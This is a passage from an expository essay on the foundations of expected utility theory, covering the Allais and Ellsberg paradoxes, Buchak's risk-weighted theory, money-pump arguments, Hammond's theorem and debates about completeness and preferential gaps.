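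Even repeating gambles often is not enough if they all succeed or fail together. In another of Carlsmith's examples, the thousand people live only if certain digits of pi are all odd. Someone who keeps betting on the same digits will win every time or lose every time. Counting the choices of everyone who shares her values does not help either. If there is a 5 per cent chance that an asteroid is heading for Earth and they all work on deflecting it, there is a 95 per cent chance that none of their work will matter.

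The argument also assumes that a gain adds the same amount whatever happened before. Schwarz describes an investment that has a 20 per cent chance of paying back ten times the stake and otherwise pays nothing. On average, it doubles the investor's money. If she invests everything she has ten times in a row, her expected fortune is 1,024 times what she started with, but her chance of having any money left is about one in ten million. The example shows that choosing the option with the best average can make ruin almost certain, even over many rounds, but it doesn't refute expected utility because the averages are of money, not utility.

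### The Allais choices

Most people are averse to risk, and expected utility theory can often explain why. In Schwarz's example, someone prefers £100 for certain to a 20 per cent chance of £1,000. If £0, £100 and £1,000 have utilities of 0, 1 and 4 for her, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8, so she is right to take the £100. On this explanation, she avoids the gamble because each extra pound is worth less to her as she gets richer.

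In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices that no utilities can explain. In the version in Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prizes are $1 million and $5 million. We can lay it out as a draw from a hundred tickets, as Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, does:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
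| A | $0 | $5m | $0 |
| B | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| C | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| D | $1m | $1m | $1m |

Most people choose A over B, because a 10 per cent chance of $5m seems better than an 11 per cent chance of $1m. Most people also choose D over C, because they don't want to risk a certain $1m. Suppose someone has both preferences and maximises expected utility, and let the utility of $0 be 0.

- She prefers A to B, so 0.1 × u($5m) is greater than 0.11 × u($1m). The utility of $5m must therefore be more than 1.1 times the utility of $1m.
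- She prefers D to C, so u($1m) is greater than 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.1 × u($5m). Subtracting 0.89 × u($1m) from both sides leaves 0.11 × u($1m) greater than 0.1 × u($5m). The utility of $5m must therefore be less than 1.1 times the utility of $1m.

They can't both be true. The table shows where she violates the sure-thing principle. A and B give the same prize as each other for tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. If we cover up the column for those tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

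Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* distinguishes three responses. We can call the usual preferences irrational, redescribe the outcomes so that the preferences fit expected utility theory, or reject the theory, as the philosopher Lara Buchak does.

### Buchak's alternative

Buchak thinks people can have two different reasons for avoiding risk. One coffee drinker can't tolerate more than one cup. Another enjoys her second cup as much as her first, but would give up a guaranteed cup only for a very valuable chance of more. Both prefer one cup for certain to an even chance of two cups or none. Expected utility theory can explain the second drinker's choice only by saying that another cup is worth less to her than the first, which she would deny.

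The economist Matthew Rabin found a further problem with explaining all risk aversion by the falling value of money. Suppose that, however rich she is, someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. If she maximises expected utility, an extra dollar must lose at least an eleventh of its value to her each time she gets $210 richer. By the time she is $20,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth at most about a ten-thousandth of what it was. Rabin proved that she would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large, which is absurd. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, treats this result as strong evidence that the falling value of money can't fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion.

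Buchak therefore represents an agent with a risk function r as well as probabilities and utilities. List the outcomes of a lottery from worst to best as x₁, …, xₙ, and let qᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The lottery's risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u(x₁) + r(q₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(qₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since she is sure to do at least that well. She then adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is her chance of getting at least that improvement. The function r never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p², an improvement she has an even chance of getting counts for only a quarter of its full value.

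Now let $0, $1m and $5m have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. In lottery C, she has a 0.99 chance of at least $1m, which adds one unit of utility, and a 0.1 chance of $5m, which adds another. The results for all four lotteries are:

| | Expected utility | REU with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 |
| B | 0.11 × 1 = 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| C | 0.89 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901 |
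| D | 1 | 1 |

With risk weighting, she prefers A to B and D to C, which is the usual pattern.

If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) points out that Buchak's theory therefore permits every set of preferences that expected utility theory permits. She agrees that an ideal agent may maximise expected utility and denies only that the agent must do so.

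### Can outcomes that exclude each other interact?

The main argument for independence is that two outcomes of a lottery never happen together. Whether a diner wants white wine may depend on whether she is eating fish, because she will have both. But nobody can draw both ticket 1 and ticket 50, so the prize for ticket 50 can't make drawing ticket 1 and getting nothing better or worse. If so, prizes that two lotteries share should cancel out when we compare them. The economist Paul Samuelson and John Broome worried that someone who rejects independence will value the same outcome inconsistently.

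Buchak can accept that the outcomes don't interact. In the calculation above, $0 has a utility of 0 wherever it appears, but a chance of $0 reduces the value of some lotteries more than others. The shared prizes cancel only if a lottery's value is the sum of separate contributions from its outcomes, and Buchak denies that it is. *Risk and Tradeoffs* (Buchak 2012) objects that expected utility theory doesn't let people care about "global" properties of a gamble, such as its minimum.

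Buchak's theory treats choosing a lottery rather like dividing goods among one's possible future selves. Someone who divides food among several people may give extra weight to the hungriest without thinking that one person's meal changes how good another's is. In the same way, Buchak's agent gives extra weight to the future selves who do worst.

A defender of independence can reply that the hungry people all exist, whereas only one of the possible selves will. If she draws ticket 50 and wins a million, it does her no good that ticket 1 would have paid a million too. This is true, but she doesn't receive the average of the prizes either. In a single choice, the fact that only one outcome will happen is not a reason to care about the minimum or to care only about the average.

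A better argument for independence is that violating it can lead someone to refuse free information. Suppose that someone with r(p) = p² is about to choose between C and D, and a friend offers to tell her first whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven. If it isn't, C and D both pay $1m. If it is, C gives her a 10/11 chance of $5m, which has a value of (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, while D has a value of 1, so she would choose C. If she accepts the offer, she will therefore choose C whenever the choice matters, which gives her the same prospects as choosing C now. Before hearing anything, she prefers D to C, so she will ask her friend not to tell her.

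The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility always seeks free evidence that bears on her decision. It seems odd for an ideal agent to avoid such evidence. Buchak's agent has a reason to avoid it, since she knows that the information would lead her to take a risk that she now thinks is too great. But she expects to respond rationally to true information, so she can't say that taking the risk would be a mistake. This seems to be a real weakness in Buchak's theory, even if, as defenders of independence claim, money pumps are needed to show that her agent can end up with a sure loss.

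### Redescribing the outcomes

Many people explain the Allais pattern by regret. Someone who chose C and drew ticket 1 would know that she had given up a certain million, whereas someone who chose A and won nothing would probably have won nothing with B either. If the outcome of drawing ticket 1 is "$0 and regret" in C but only "$0" in A, then A and C still differ when the last column is covered up, and expected utility theory permits both preferences.

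The regret may have to be very strong, though. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for winning nothing, $1m and $5m, C has an expected utility of 1.09 without regret. Regret happens with a probability of only 0.01, so to make D better it has to lower utility by more than 9, which is nine times the difference between winning nothing and winning $1m. If $5m has a utility of only 1.2, regret has to lower utility by more than 1, which is still as bad as losing the million. If she would still choose D knowing that she would forget the whole episode immediately afterwards, a painful feeling of regret isn't her reason.

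Redescription is more convincing when the agent plainly cares about the extra feature. *Why you must maximize expected utility* discusses a parent with an old car to give to one of two children. The parent doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than pick one. This appears to violate independence, because a coin toss between two equally good outcomes should be exactly as good as either. The post answers that "my younger child got the car after a coin toss" is a different outcome from "I gave my younger child the car". It adds that the parent might object to letting the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher decide, even if each child had the same chance. The parent therefore cares about more than the probabilities, and the description of the outcomes has to include whatever matters to the parent.

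Without some limit on what we may add to an outcome, this method would vindicate any ranking of lotteries. We could include in each outcome the lottery that produced it, and give every outcome of a lottery a utility equal to that lottery's REU. The lottery's expected utility would then equal its REU, so Buchak's agent would maximise expected utility. Redescription also creates a difficulty for the theorems, which assume that the agent has preferences over lotteries that combine the outcomes in every possible way. One such lottery would give someone "$0 and regret at turning down a certain million" when nobody had offered her one.

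Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson avoid some of these problems by extending Jeffrey's theory, in which agents assign utilities to events. In their 2017 version, the events include facts about what would have happened otherwise. An agent can then give a lower value to "I won nothing, but would certainly have won something if I had chosen differently" than to "I won nothing, and might well have won nothing anyway". In another version, she can value chances themselves, so raising her chance of winning from 99 to 100 per cent may matter more to her than raising it from 10 to 11 per cent. She can have the Allais preferences and still maximise expected value. If this is right, the Allais pattern refutes only the combination of expected utility with a narrow view of what people care about.

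### Later objections to Buchak's theory

Even philosophers who reject independence may not accept Buchak's replacement, because it allows an agent to pay to avoid a coin toss between two options that she finds equally good. Suppose again that r(p) = p², and that an agent can choose between a certain prize with a utility of 1 and a gamble with an even chance of a utility of 4 and otherwise 0. She is indifferent, because the gamble's value is 0.5² × 4 = 1. If a coin toss decides which option she gets, she has a 0.75 chance of at least 1 and a 0.25 chance of 4, so the value is 0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75, which is less than the value of either option.

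According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Luke Williamson in 2024 defended an alternative that doesn't have this consequence. On their theory, anyone indifferent between two options is also indifferent between either of them and a random choice between them. The theory also lets an agent's attitude to risk depend on how much utility is at stake, which Buchak's single risk function doesn't allow.

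Another question is how much of the agent's life a lottery should include. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) responds to Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg on the Allais preferences and to James Joyce on betting. The difficulty with the Allais preferences is that an outcome is supposed to include everything the agent cares about, and winning a million leaves most of that unsettled. Suppose that she also has an even chance, independent of the draw, of recovering from an illness, and that recovery would add 10 to her utility whatever she won. If we apply r(p) = p² to her whole situation, D has a value of 3.5 and C about 3.54. She now prefers C, although she preferred D when we left out the illness. She still prefers A to B, so the Allais pattern has disappeared.

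Buchak's defenders could apply the risk function to each lottery separately and ignore the rest of the agent's life, but an agent who cares about the minimum because she doesn't want things to go very badly should care how badly her whole life could go. Adding uncertainty about the rest of her life also makes her behave more like someone who maximises expected utility. If there are n equally likely levels of background utility, far enough apart that no prize can bridge the gap between them, she chooses between lotteries as if her risk function were [(n − 1)p + p²]/n, which approaches p as n grows. So even if Buchak's attitude to risk is rationally permissible, expected utility may be a good model of how an agent with that attitude makes small choices in a very uncertain life.

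## Arguments from sequences of choices

Someone who violates independence can fairly ask how this harms her. Philosophers try to answer with money-pump arguments, which describe a series of offers that would lead her to pay for something she could have kept for free. They have also used such arguments against cyclic preferences and, more controversially, against preferential gaps.

The offers don't have to be likely, because Gustafsson assumes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that nobody is rational merely by luck. If an agent's preferences would force her to choose irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational even if she never faces it. He also assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. The agent has to know the whole series of offers in advance, because a trader with secret information can take money from even a rational agent.

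### The standard pump and foresight

Gustafsson imagines an academic in 1955 with a job offer from a corrupt dean. She could be a full professor on $5,000 (A), an associate professor on $5,500 (B) or an assistant professor on $6,000 (C). She cares more about prestige when the salaries are close, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But C pays so much more than A that she prefers C to A. She starts with A, and the dean makes her three offers in turn:

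1. She may swap A for C.
2. If she accepts, she may swap C for B.
3. If she accepts again, she may swap B for A by paying a $20 bribe.

Suppose she would pay $20 to have A instead of B. If she considers each offer on its own, she accepts all three and ends up with the job she started with and $20 less.

But she knows which offers are coming, so she can use backward induction, working out what she would do at the end and reasoning back to the beginning. If she had B, she would pay the bribe to get A. Swapping C for B would therefore leave her with A less $20. She prefers C to that, so she would refuse the swap. So if she accepts C now, she will keep it. She prefers C to A, so she accepts C, refuses the next offer and pays nothing.

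### The Upfront Money Pump

In 2000 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz published a money pump that works against people who reason backwards. The exploiter repeats any offer the agent refuses, until he has made three offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) explain its weakness in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. To see that she should accept an offer, the agent has to predict what she would do after refusing it, assuming that she would then choose rationally. But if refusing is irrational, she might make further mistakes afterwards, or at least stop trusting herself to choose well.

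Their own Upfront Money Pump avoids this problem by putting the payment first and ending the series as soon as the agent accepts anything. The dean's offers would now be:

1. She may pay $20 and keep A.
2. If she refuses, she may swap A for B.
3. If she refuses again, she may swap A for C.

If she refused all three offers, she would keep A for free. But if she got as far as the offer of C, she would take it, because she prefers C to A. So when the dean offers her B, she is in effect choosing between B and C, and she would take B. At the start, then, she is choosing between A less $20 and B. She prefers A less $20, so she pays $20 for a job she already had.

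This proof assumes that she stays rational, and expects to, for as long as she has made no irrational choices, but it assumes nothing about how she would behave after one. Suppose that it is rational for her to refuse to pay. She is then still rational, and still trusts herself, when the dean offers her B. If it were rational to refuse B as well, she would go on to take C. But she can foresee this and she prefers B to C, so refusing B can't be rational, and she would take it. She can foresee at the start that she would take B, and she prefers A less $20 to B, so it isn't rational to refuse to pay.

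The dean can also take much more than $20. If a difference of one cent never changes which of two jobs she prefers, he can use a longer series of offers to make her pay over a million dollars at the start.

Gustafsson agrees that paying is sensible given her preferences, since she will end up with B if she refuses. He considers the preferences themselves irrational, because they are the only reason she can't refuse everything and keep A.

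*Rational choice* defends a more lenient standard, on which someone's choices are rational if every series of decisions leaves her with something she would have accepted in a single choice from all the initial options. Some people with cyclic preferences meet this standard. If the academic would accept A, B or C from the initial options, but not A less $20, she can refuse to pay and take B. Gustafsson calls a similar policy self-regulation. He objects that she knows she is choosing between A less $20 and B, and she prefers A less $20. He also constructs a series of gambles in which she would have rejected every outcome she can foresee, so the policy no longer tells her to refuse to pay.

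Some critics think money-pump arguments prove too much, because an endless series of offers might exploit someone whose preferences are faultless. Suppose each offer gives her a little more money and she can stop at any time, but if she never stops she has to return it all and pay a penalty. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require her to accept every offer, because if it did, she would foresee the penalty and refuse the first one. She still has to stop somewhere, and so give up money she could have had. He therefore treats it as a sign of irrationality to pay for what one could have kept, but not to miss out on a sure gain.

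### A pump for independence

Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a one-third chance of $3 million to a two-thirds chance of $1 million, because she might get nothing either way and $3 million is a better prize. This violates independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair with the same one-third chance of nothing added to each.

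To turn this into a pump, give her a ticket that depends on a die. If the die lands on 1 to 4, she gets a coin toss for $3 million, and otherwise she gets nothing, so her chance of $3 million is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Before the roll, she can pay $1,000 to avoid any further offers. Her decision tree is:

- **She pays $1,000.**
  - The die lands on 1–4 (probability 2/3): she gets the coin toss for $3 million, less $1,000.
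  - The die lands on 5–6 (probability 1/3): she gets nothing and has lost $1,000.
- **She refuses to pay.**
  - The die lands on 1–4 (probability 2/3): she chooses between the coin toss for $3 million and $1 million for certain.
  - The die lands on 5–6 (probability 1/3): she gets nothing.

If she refuses to pay and the die lands on 1 to 4, she will take the certain $1 million. Refusing therefore gives her a two-thirds chance of $1 million, while paying gives her a one-third chance of $3 million, less $1,000. If $1,000 is too little to change her mind, she prefers to pay. But she could have refused to pay and then kept the coin toss, which would have left her $1,000 better off however the die and the coin landed.

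The same trick works on Buchak's agent with r(p) = p², who would rather not know whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven. Suppose she has a certain $1 million and, if the ticket is among those eleven, will be offered a swap for a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which she is free to refuse. She knows she would accept, and this lowers the present value of her prospects from 1 to 0.9901. She would therefore pay any fee that lowers her utility by less than 0.0099 to cancel the offer in advance.

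### Decision-tree separability

These arguments work only if we can predict what the agent will do later from her preferences between the options she will then have. Gustafsson assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose at a point depends only on what can still be reached from there. For example, once the die has landed on 4, a choice between $1 million and a coin toss is the same as it would have been without the die.

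Anyone who rejects independence has an obvious reason to question this. The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that if someone doesn't maximise expected utility, the risks she has already run can affect what she should do next, even if the bad outcomes didn't happen. The woman with the die liked the coin toss for $3 million as part of a gamble in which she might have got nothing anyway. If this risk still affects her choice after the roll, she will keep the coin toss and has no reason to pay the $1,000.

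The case of the parent with one car and two children makes Machina's view attractive. The parent wanted to toss a coin, and the younger child has won the toss. If the past were irrelevant, the parent would now want to toss again, and again after that. But we have already counted the fair toss as part of the outcome, which explains why the parent stops. The woman with the die would have to care about the bare fact that it could have landed on 5, which is harder to understand.

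There is also a general argument for separability. On one view, being rational means doing what makes most sense from one's present perspective. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* explains that, if this view is right, what someone did or cared about last week isn't relevant to what it is rational for her to do now. She may remember the risk she ran, but the memory gives her a reason to keep the coin toss only if she still cares about that risk.

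### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended another way to escape money pumps, called resolute choice. A resolute agent makes a plan and keeps to it, even when she would have chosen differently without it. The academic could plan to refuse every offer. She would then turn down C at the end and keep A for free.

Gustafsson asks what she wants when she turns down C. If she still prefers C, and her preferences already include everything she cares about, she is choosing what she likes less, even if this looks like ordinary willpower. She may reply that the plan got her A for free, when without it she would have paid $20. That was a good reason to make the plan, but not to keep to it once the dean is offering her C, because she is then choosing between A and something she prefers.

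Alternatively, making the plan may have changed her preferences, so that she now prefers A to C. Gustafsson thinks this supports the money-pump argument, because she avoids the pump only by giving up her cyclic preferences. He also points out that changing her preferences is an option that wasn't in the original decision tree and might not be worth taking. He makes the same point about the suggestion that a plan leaves her unable to depart from it, and adds that people seem able to break their plans.

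Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, gives a reason to think that a temporary change of preferences isn't a defeat. She thinks we should use someone's basic desires, such as the desire for money, to judge whether she takes good means to her ends, and not her preferences between whole outcomes. These desires may permit more than one ranking of the same options, so the academic could keep her cyclic preferences most of the time and change them when she meets a dean who takes bribes. Thoma concludes that we can justify acyclic preferences, and the sure-thing principle, only to people who want their dispositions to choose to be stable.

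Finally, the academic may care about keeping to her plans. She would then prefer "A, having kept to my plan" to "C, having broken it", even though she prefers C to A. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake. When she made the plan, she already hoped that she would take C if she had to choose between A and C, and merely having made a plan doesn't give her a reason to choose A. He makes a similar objection to someone who hates falling for money pumps. By the time she is choosing, she can no longer have A for free, so that loss is a sunk cost. The same reasoning would apply to Machina's forgone risks.

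Gustafsson admits that this restriction, like his rule for telling outcomes apart, goes beyond formal consistency. So money pumps can't show that independence is a requirement of consistency alone. His separability premise is also close to independence. Under independence, adding the same chance of nothing to $1 million and to the coin toss shouldn't change which she prefers. Under separability, having earlier faced a chance of nothing shouldn't change which she chooses. Separability is easier to accept because that chance has passed, so the pump does strengthen the case for independence. But it is unlikely to convince someone who thinks, like Machina, that a risk can still matter after it has passed. The argument against cyclic preferences seems stronger, because the academic hasn't run any risks that she could still care about.

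### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond reached similar conclusions without an exploiter. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, considers rules for choosing in decision trees, which can include chance events with known probabilities and uncertain events without them. A rule specifies which options are acceptable at each point of choice. It may accept several, but it always accepts at least one. Grilo (2026), in a post also called *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, gives a plain-language summary of the premises that an AI model wrote and Hammond praised:

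1. Consequentialism: if two trees make the same consequences available, acceptable choices lead to the same consequences in both. If regret or sunk costs ought to affect a decision, they have to count as part of the consequences.
2. Consistency: what is acceptable at a point in a tree is whatever would be acceptable if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
3. Unrestricted domain: the rule applies to every possible finite tree with consequences of the relevant kind.
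4. Continuity: a small change in the odds can't suddenly make an acceptable option unacceptable.
5. State-independence: if the state of the world makes no difference to what the agent receives, it makes no difference to her choice.

An agent's choices satisfy the first three premises if and only if they maximise complete and transitive rankings that satisfy independence and a weak version of the sure-thing principle.

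The die example also shows where independence comes from. In one tree, the agent chooses before the roll between a two-thirds chance of $1 million and a one-third chance of $3 million. In another, the roll comes first, and if it lands on 1 to 4 she chooses between $1 million and the coin toss. Both trees make the same two lotteries available, so consequentialism requires her to end up with the same one. If she prefers a certain $1 million to the coin toss, consistency requires her to take it after the roll. She must therefore also choose the two-thirds chance of $1 million before the roll, as independence requires.

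The premises also exclude cycles. Suppose that the academic would choose A over B, B over C and C over A. If she chooses from all three at once, her rule has to accept at least one of them. Suppose it accepts A. Now suppose she faces a decision tree in which she can take B immediately or go on to choose between A and C. Consequentialism implies that she must be able to end up with A. But consistency implies that she would choose C over A if she went on, so she would never end up with A. If the rule accepts B or C instead, a rearranged tree leads to the same problem. A similar argument about ties gives full transitivity.

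Consistency plays the same role in the argument as decision-tree separability, and people who violate independence can give up either separability or consequentialism. The woman who pays $1,000 satisfies consistency but violates consequentialism, because she ends up with different lotteries in trees that make the same ones available. A resolute woman gets the same lottery in both trees, but only by choosing the coin toss after the roll, even though she would have chosen $1 million if there had been no roll.

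Deriving expected utility still requires continuity. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but wouldn't accept any chance of death for the second bar. She can satisfy Hammond's first three premises by always minimising her chance of death and considering candy only to break ties. But no assignment of real numbers to the three outcomes gives expected values that match her preferences. Adding continuity excludes her and everyone else who doesn't maximise expected utility. State-independence and two technical assumptions about which consequences are available then let us derive the agent's probabilities as well.

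### Indifference and preferential gaps

Completeness follows almost immediately from the assumption that the rule always accepts something. Given two options, it must accept one or both, and if it accepts both, the agent counts as indifferent in Hammond's theorem. But someone who can't compare life in the army with life in the priesthood, and would pick one arbitrarily, also finds both acceptable. Anthony DiGiovanni raised this problem in a comment on the summary, and Grilo agreed that the theorem shows only that we can describe that person's behaviour as if they had a complete ranking.

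The premises restrict what she may do over several choices. For instance, if she always chooses better-paid army life over ordinary army life, she can't also treat the priesthood as interchangeable with both. But she can satisfy the premises by choosing as someone with a complete ranking would, without judging how the priesthood compares with army life.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, starts from regret instead. In an example he borrows from Savage, a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference seems trifling, until he realises he would never pay that much for one if he already had the car. Hammond is concerned with regrets over mistakes like this, which people can foresee, and not over bad luck in a lottery that was worth entering. He proves again that an agent who avoids such regrets in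 every decision tree has complete and transitive preferences that satisfy independence, and again needs continuity to derive expected utility.

Hammond takes this result to exclude incomparable options. But he defines an agent as indifferent between two options if neither would be regrettable, and he assumes that at least one of them never would be. Completeness follows from this definition and assumption. If neither the army nor the priesthood would be a regrettable choice, he has to call the agent indifferent, whether or not she can compare them.

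### Ellsberg's urns

Savage's agent has an exact probability for everything that affects her choices. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described reasonable-looking choices that don't fit any probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each of which is black or yellow, in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and these are the available bets:

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
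|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. If someone assigns probabilities to the colors and wants the better chance of $100, preferring bet 1 to bet 2 means she thinks red is more likely than black. Preferring bet 4 to bet 3 means she thinks black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, and therefore that black is more likely than red. Having both preferences also violates the sure-thing principle, because bets 1 and 2 pay the same as each other if the ball is yellow, and so do bets 3 and 4.

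These people are averse to ambiguity. They like bets 1 and 4 because they know that the chances of winning are exactly one third and two thirds, respectively. Gustafsson designed a money pump against them in 2022, but it assumes that they assign a probability to the ball being red or black, which they may deny. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) avoids this difficulty by making assumptions only about preferences between bets.

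Their argument applies to another of Ellsberg's examples, which has two urns of red and black balls. Half the balls in the known urn are red, and nobody has said anything about the proportion in the mystery urn. Someone will draw a ball from each. An ambiguity-averse woman would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the mystery urn, and she has the same preference for black. Now suppose that she is about to learn whether the two balls match:

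- If they match, the two bets on red win in exactly the same cases, so she will be indifferent between them. The same is true of the two bets on black.
- If they differ, red from the known urn wins exactly when black from the mystery urn wins, and black from the known urn wins exactly when red from the mystery urn wins. So if she still prefers the known urn for black, she must now prefer the mystery urn for red.

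So for at least one colour, she prefers the known urn now but won't prefer it after she learns whether the balls match, whatever the answer is. Elga and Gustafsson call this a preference reversal.

Suppose the colour is red, and she has the bet on red from the known urn but owes $1 for it. She can pay another $1 to keep this bet without learning anything more. If she refuses, she will learn whether the balls match and can then swap her bet for a free bet on red from the mystery urn. She would swap whatever she learned, because she would no longer prefer the known urn and would save $1. Her first choice is therefore between the known urn for $2 and the mystery urn for free. If she dislikes ambiguity enough, she pays the extra dollar, although she could have kept her original bet without paying it. Like the Upfront Money Pump, this series requires her to choose rationally only if her earlier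 choices were rational.

### What an ambiguity-averse agent could deny

Ellsberg claimed that ambiguity-averse people don't throw away utility. Defending this claim requires rejecting one of Elga and Gustafsson's assumptions, one of which is that someone who prefers the known urn would pay at least a small amount for it.

She could deny this if she used ambiguity only to break ties. But then she wouldn't pay anything to avoid the mystery urn, and Ellsberg had in mind people who would.

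Elga and Gustafsson also assume that once she has learned something, her preferences between bets depend only on what they pay in the cases she hasn't ruled out. If she has tickets in a draw from 1 to 500 and learns that the winning number is 5 or 18, she can ignore what they would have paid on any other number. The assumption is very plausible, and it doesn't presuppose the sure-thing principle, which concerns her preferences before she learns anything. Someone who agrees with Machina could still reject the assumption, because they think that possibilities they have ruled out can matter.

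She could instead be resolute and plan to keep her original bet whatever she hears, but she would then face Gustafsson's question of why she keeps a bet she no longer prefers. Or she could accept that she is exploitable and deny that this makes her irrational. Elga and Gustafsson's conclusion is conditional on the link between exploitability and irrationality, and they acknowledge that defenders of that link would also have to show that suitable preferences without ambiguity aversion are safe from money pumps.

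Perhaps her most natural reply is that her preferences aren't complete. If she has no idea how many red balls are in the mystery urn, she may neither prefer one bet to another nor be indifferent between them. Some theories of ambiguity describe people this way. The proof doesn't apply to these theories, because it assumes that she can compare the bets both before and after she learns whether the balls match. Elga and Gustafsson rely on Gustafsson's separate argument against these theories, which is that preferential gaps also make people exploitable.

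## Must an ideal agent be able to compare every pair of options?

Elga and Gustafsson's reply to people with incomplete preferences works only if preferential gaps are irrational, and many philosophers and economists find gaps reasonable. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. He thought other axioms also describe real people inaccurately, but completeness was the one he found hard to accept even as a standard of rationality.

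### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Ruth Chang imagines someone choosing between a career as a corporate lawyer and a career as a philosopher. Suppose that the legal job pays $99,000 and the philosophy job pays $70,000, and that after careful thought she prefers neither. She might seem to be indifferent. But if she were, an extra $1,000 for the lawyer should settle the matter, just as an extra dollar would settle a choice between two piles of ten dollars. The small-improvement argument concludes from this that she has a preferential gap:

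1. She doesn't prefer law at $99,000 to philosophy, and she doesn't prefer philosophy to law at $99,000.
2. She prefers law at $100,000 to law at $99,000.
3. She doesn't prefer law at $100,000 to philosophy.
4. If she were indifferent between law at $99,000 and philosophy, she would prefer law at $100,000 to philosophy, by transitivity.
5. So she isn't indifferent between law at $99,000 and philosophy, and she doesn't prefer either one.

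*The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) points out that someone who is surer of completeness than of transitivity can reverse the argument. The person in the example prefers neither job at the original salaries, so completeness implies that she is indifferent between them. But she prefers law at $100,000 to law at $99,000 and not to philosophy, so her preferences aren't transitive. If steps 1 to 3 describe her rational preferences correctly, we have to give up completeness or transitivity as a requirement, and the example doesn't show which.

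Messerli and Reuter thought they could avoid assuming transitivity by substituting one job for the other in step 3. This would be legitimate if the jobs were identical, but the agent is at most indifferent between them. The principle that we can always substitute one option for another when she is indifferent between them implies the kind of transitivity that step 4 uses.

Some people seem to have intransitive indifferences. If the coffee drinker who can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar cared only about taste, she would be indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but would still prefer three to one. However, an ideal agent might notice that the cup with one lump tastes different from the cup with three, while the cup with two doesn't, and so distinguish one lump from two indirectly. Transitivity also seems the safer principle in the career example. If the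 person choosing a career were really indifferent between philosophy and the worse-paid legal job, it would be hard to explain why an extra $1,000 that she wants makes no difference.

van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, show that the small-improvement argument is one of three arguments with the same conclusion, and work out the exact rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. They also conclude that the arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice. Someone with a gap can still choose sensibly from all three jobs, for example, by ruling out law at $99,000 and taking either of the others. van Hees and colleagues suggest that the arguments reveal a problem for rational choice only if the agent's preferences are complete.

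### Gaps, parity, vagueness and ignorance

Even if we accept transitivity, we can understand the woman's attitude to the two careers in several ways. On the simplest view, there is no fact about how the careers compare for her. Chang thinks they are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". Completeness is false on either view, because it allows only preference and indifference.

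John Broome has defended the view that such comparisons are vague. There is no exact number of hairs below which a man is bald, and there may be no exact salary above which she prefers law. At $99,000 and $100,000, it may be neither true nor false that she prefers law. In that case steps 1 and 3 aren't true, and completeness may still hold. It may be true that she either prefers one career or is indifferent, even though it is indeterminate which, just as a borderline man is either bald or not.

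Or she may not know how the careers compare. Donald Regan argued in 1989 that a fully rational person would never be justified in accepting steps 1 to 3, and should say only that she is uncertain. This is plausible for people, who often don't know what a career would be like. But an ideal agent can take uncertainty into account, as the walker does with rain. If her estimates of the two careers were exactly equal on average, an extra $1,000 would make law better. So ignorance doesn't explain why the extra money shouldn't affect her choice, even though it explains why she can't say which career is better.

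Some people object to completeness because nobody could form an opinion about every possible pair of options. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson answers that a preference is a disposition to rank two things if one were to compare them. Similarly, a calculator can work out the sum of any two numbers without storing every sum. This is a good answer, but it doesn't help with the two careers, because the woman has compared them and still has no ranking.

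### A loss that she may choose but doesn't have to

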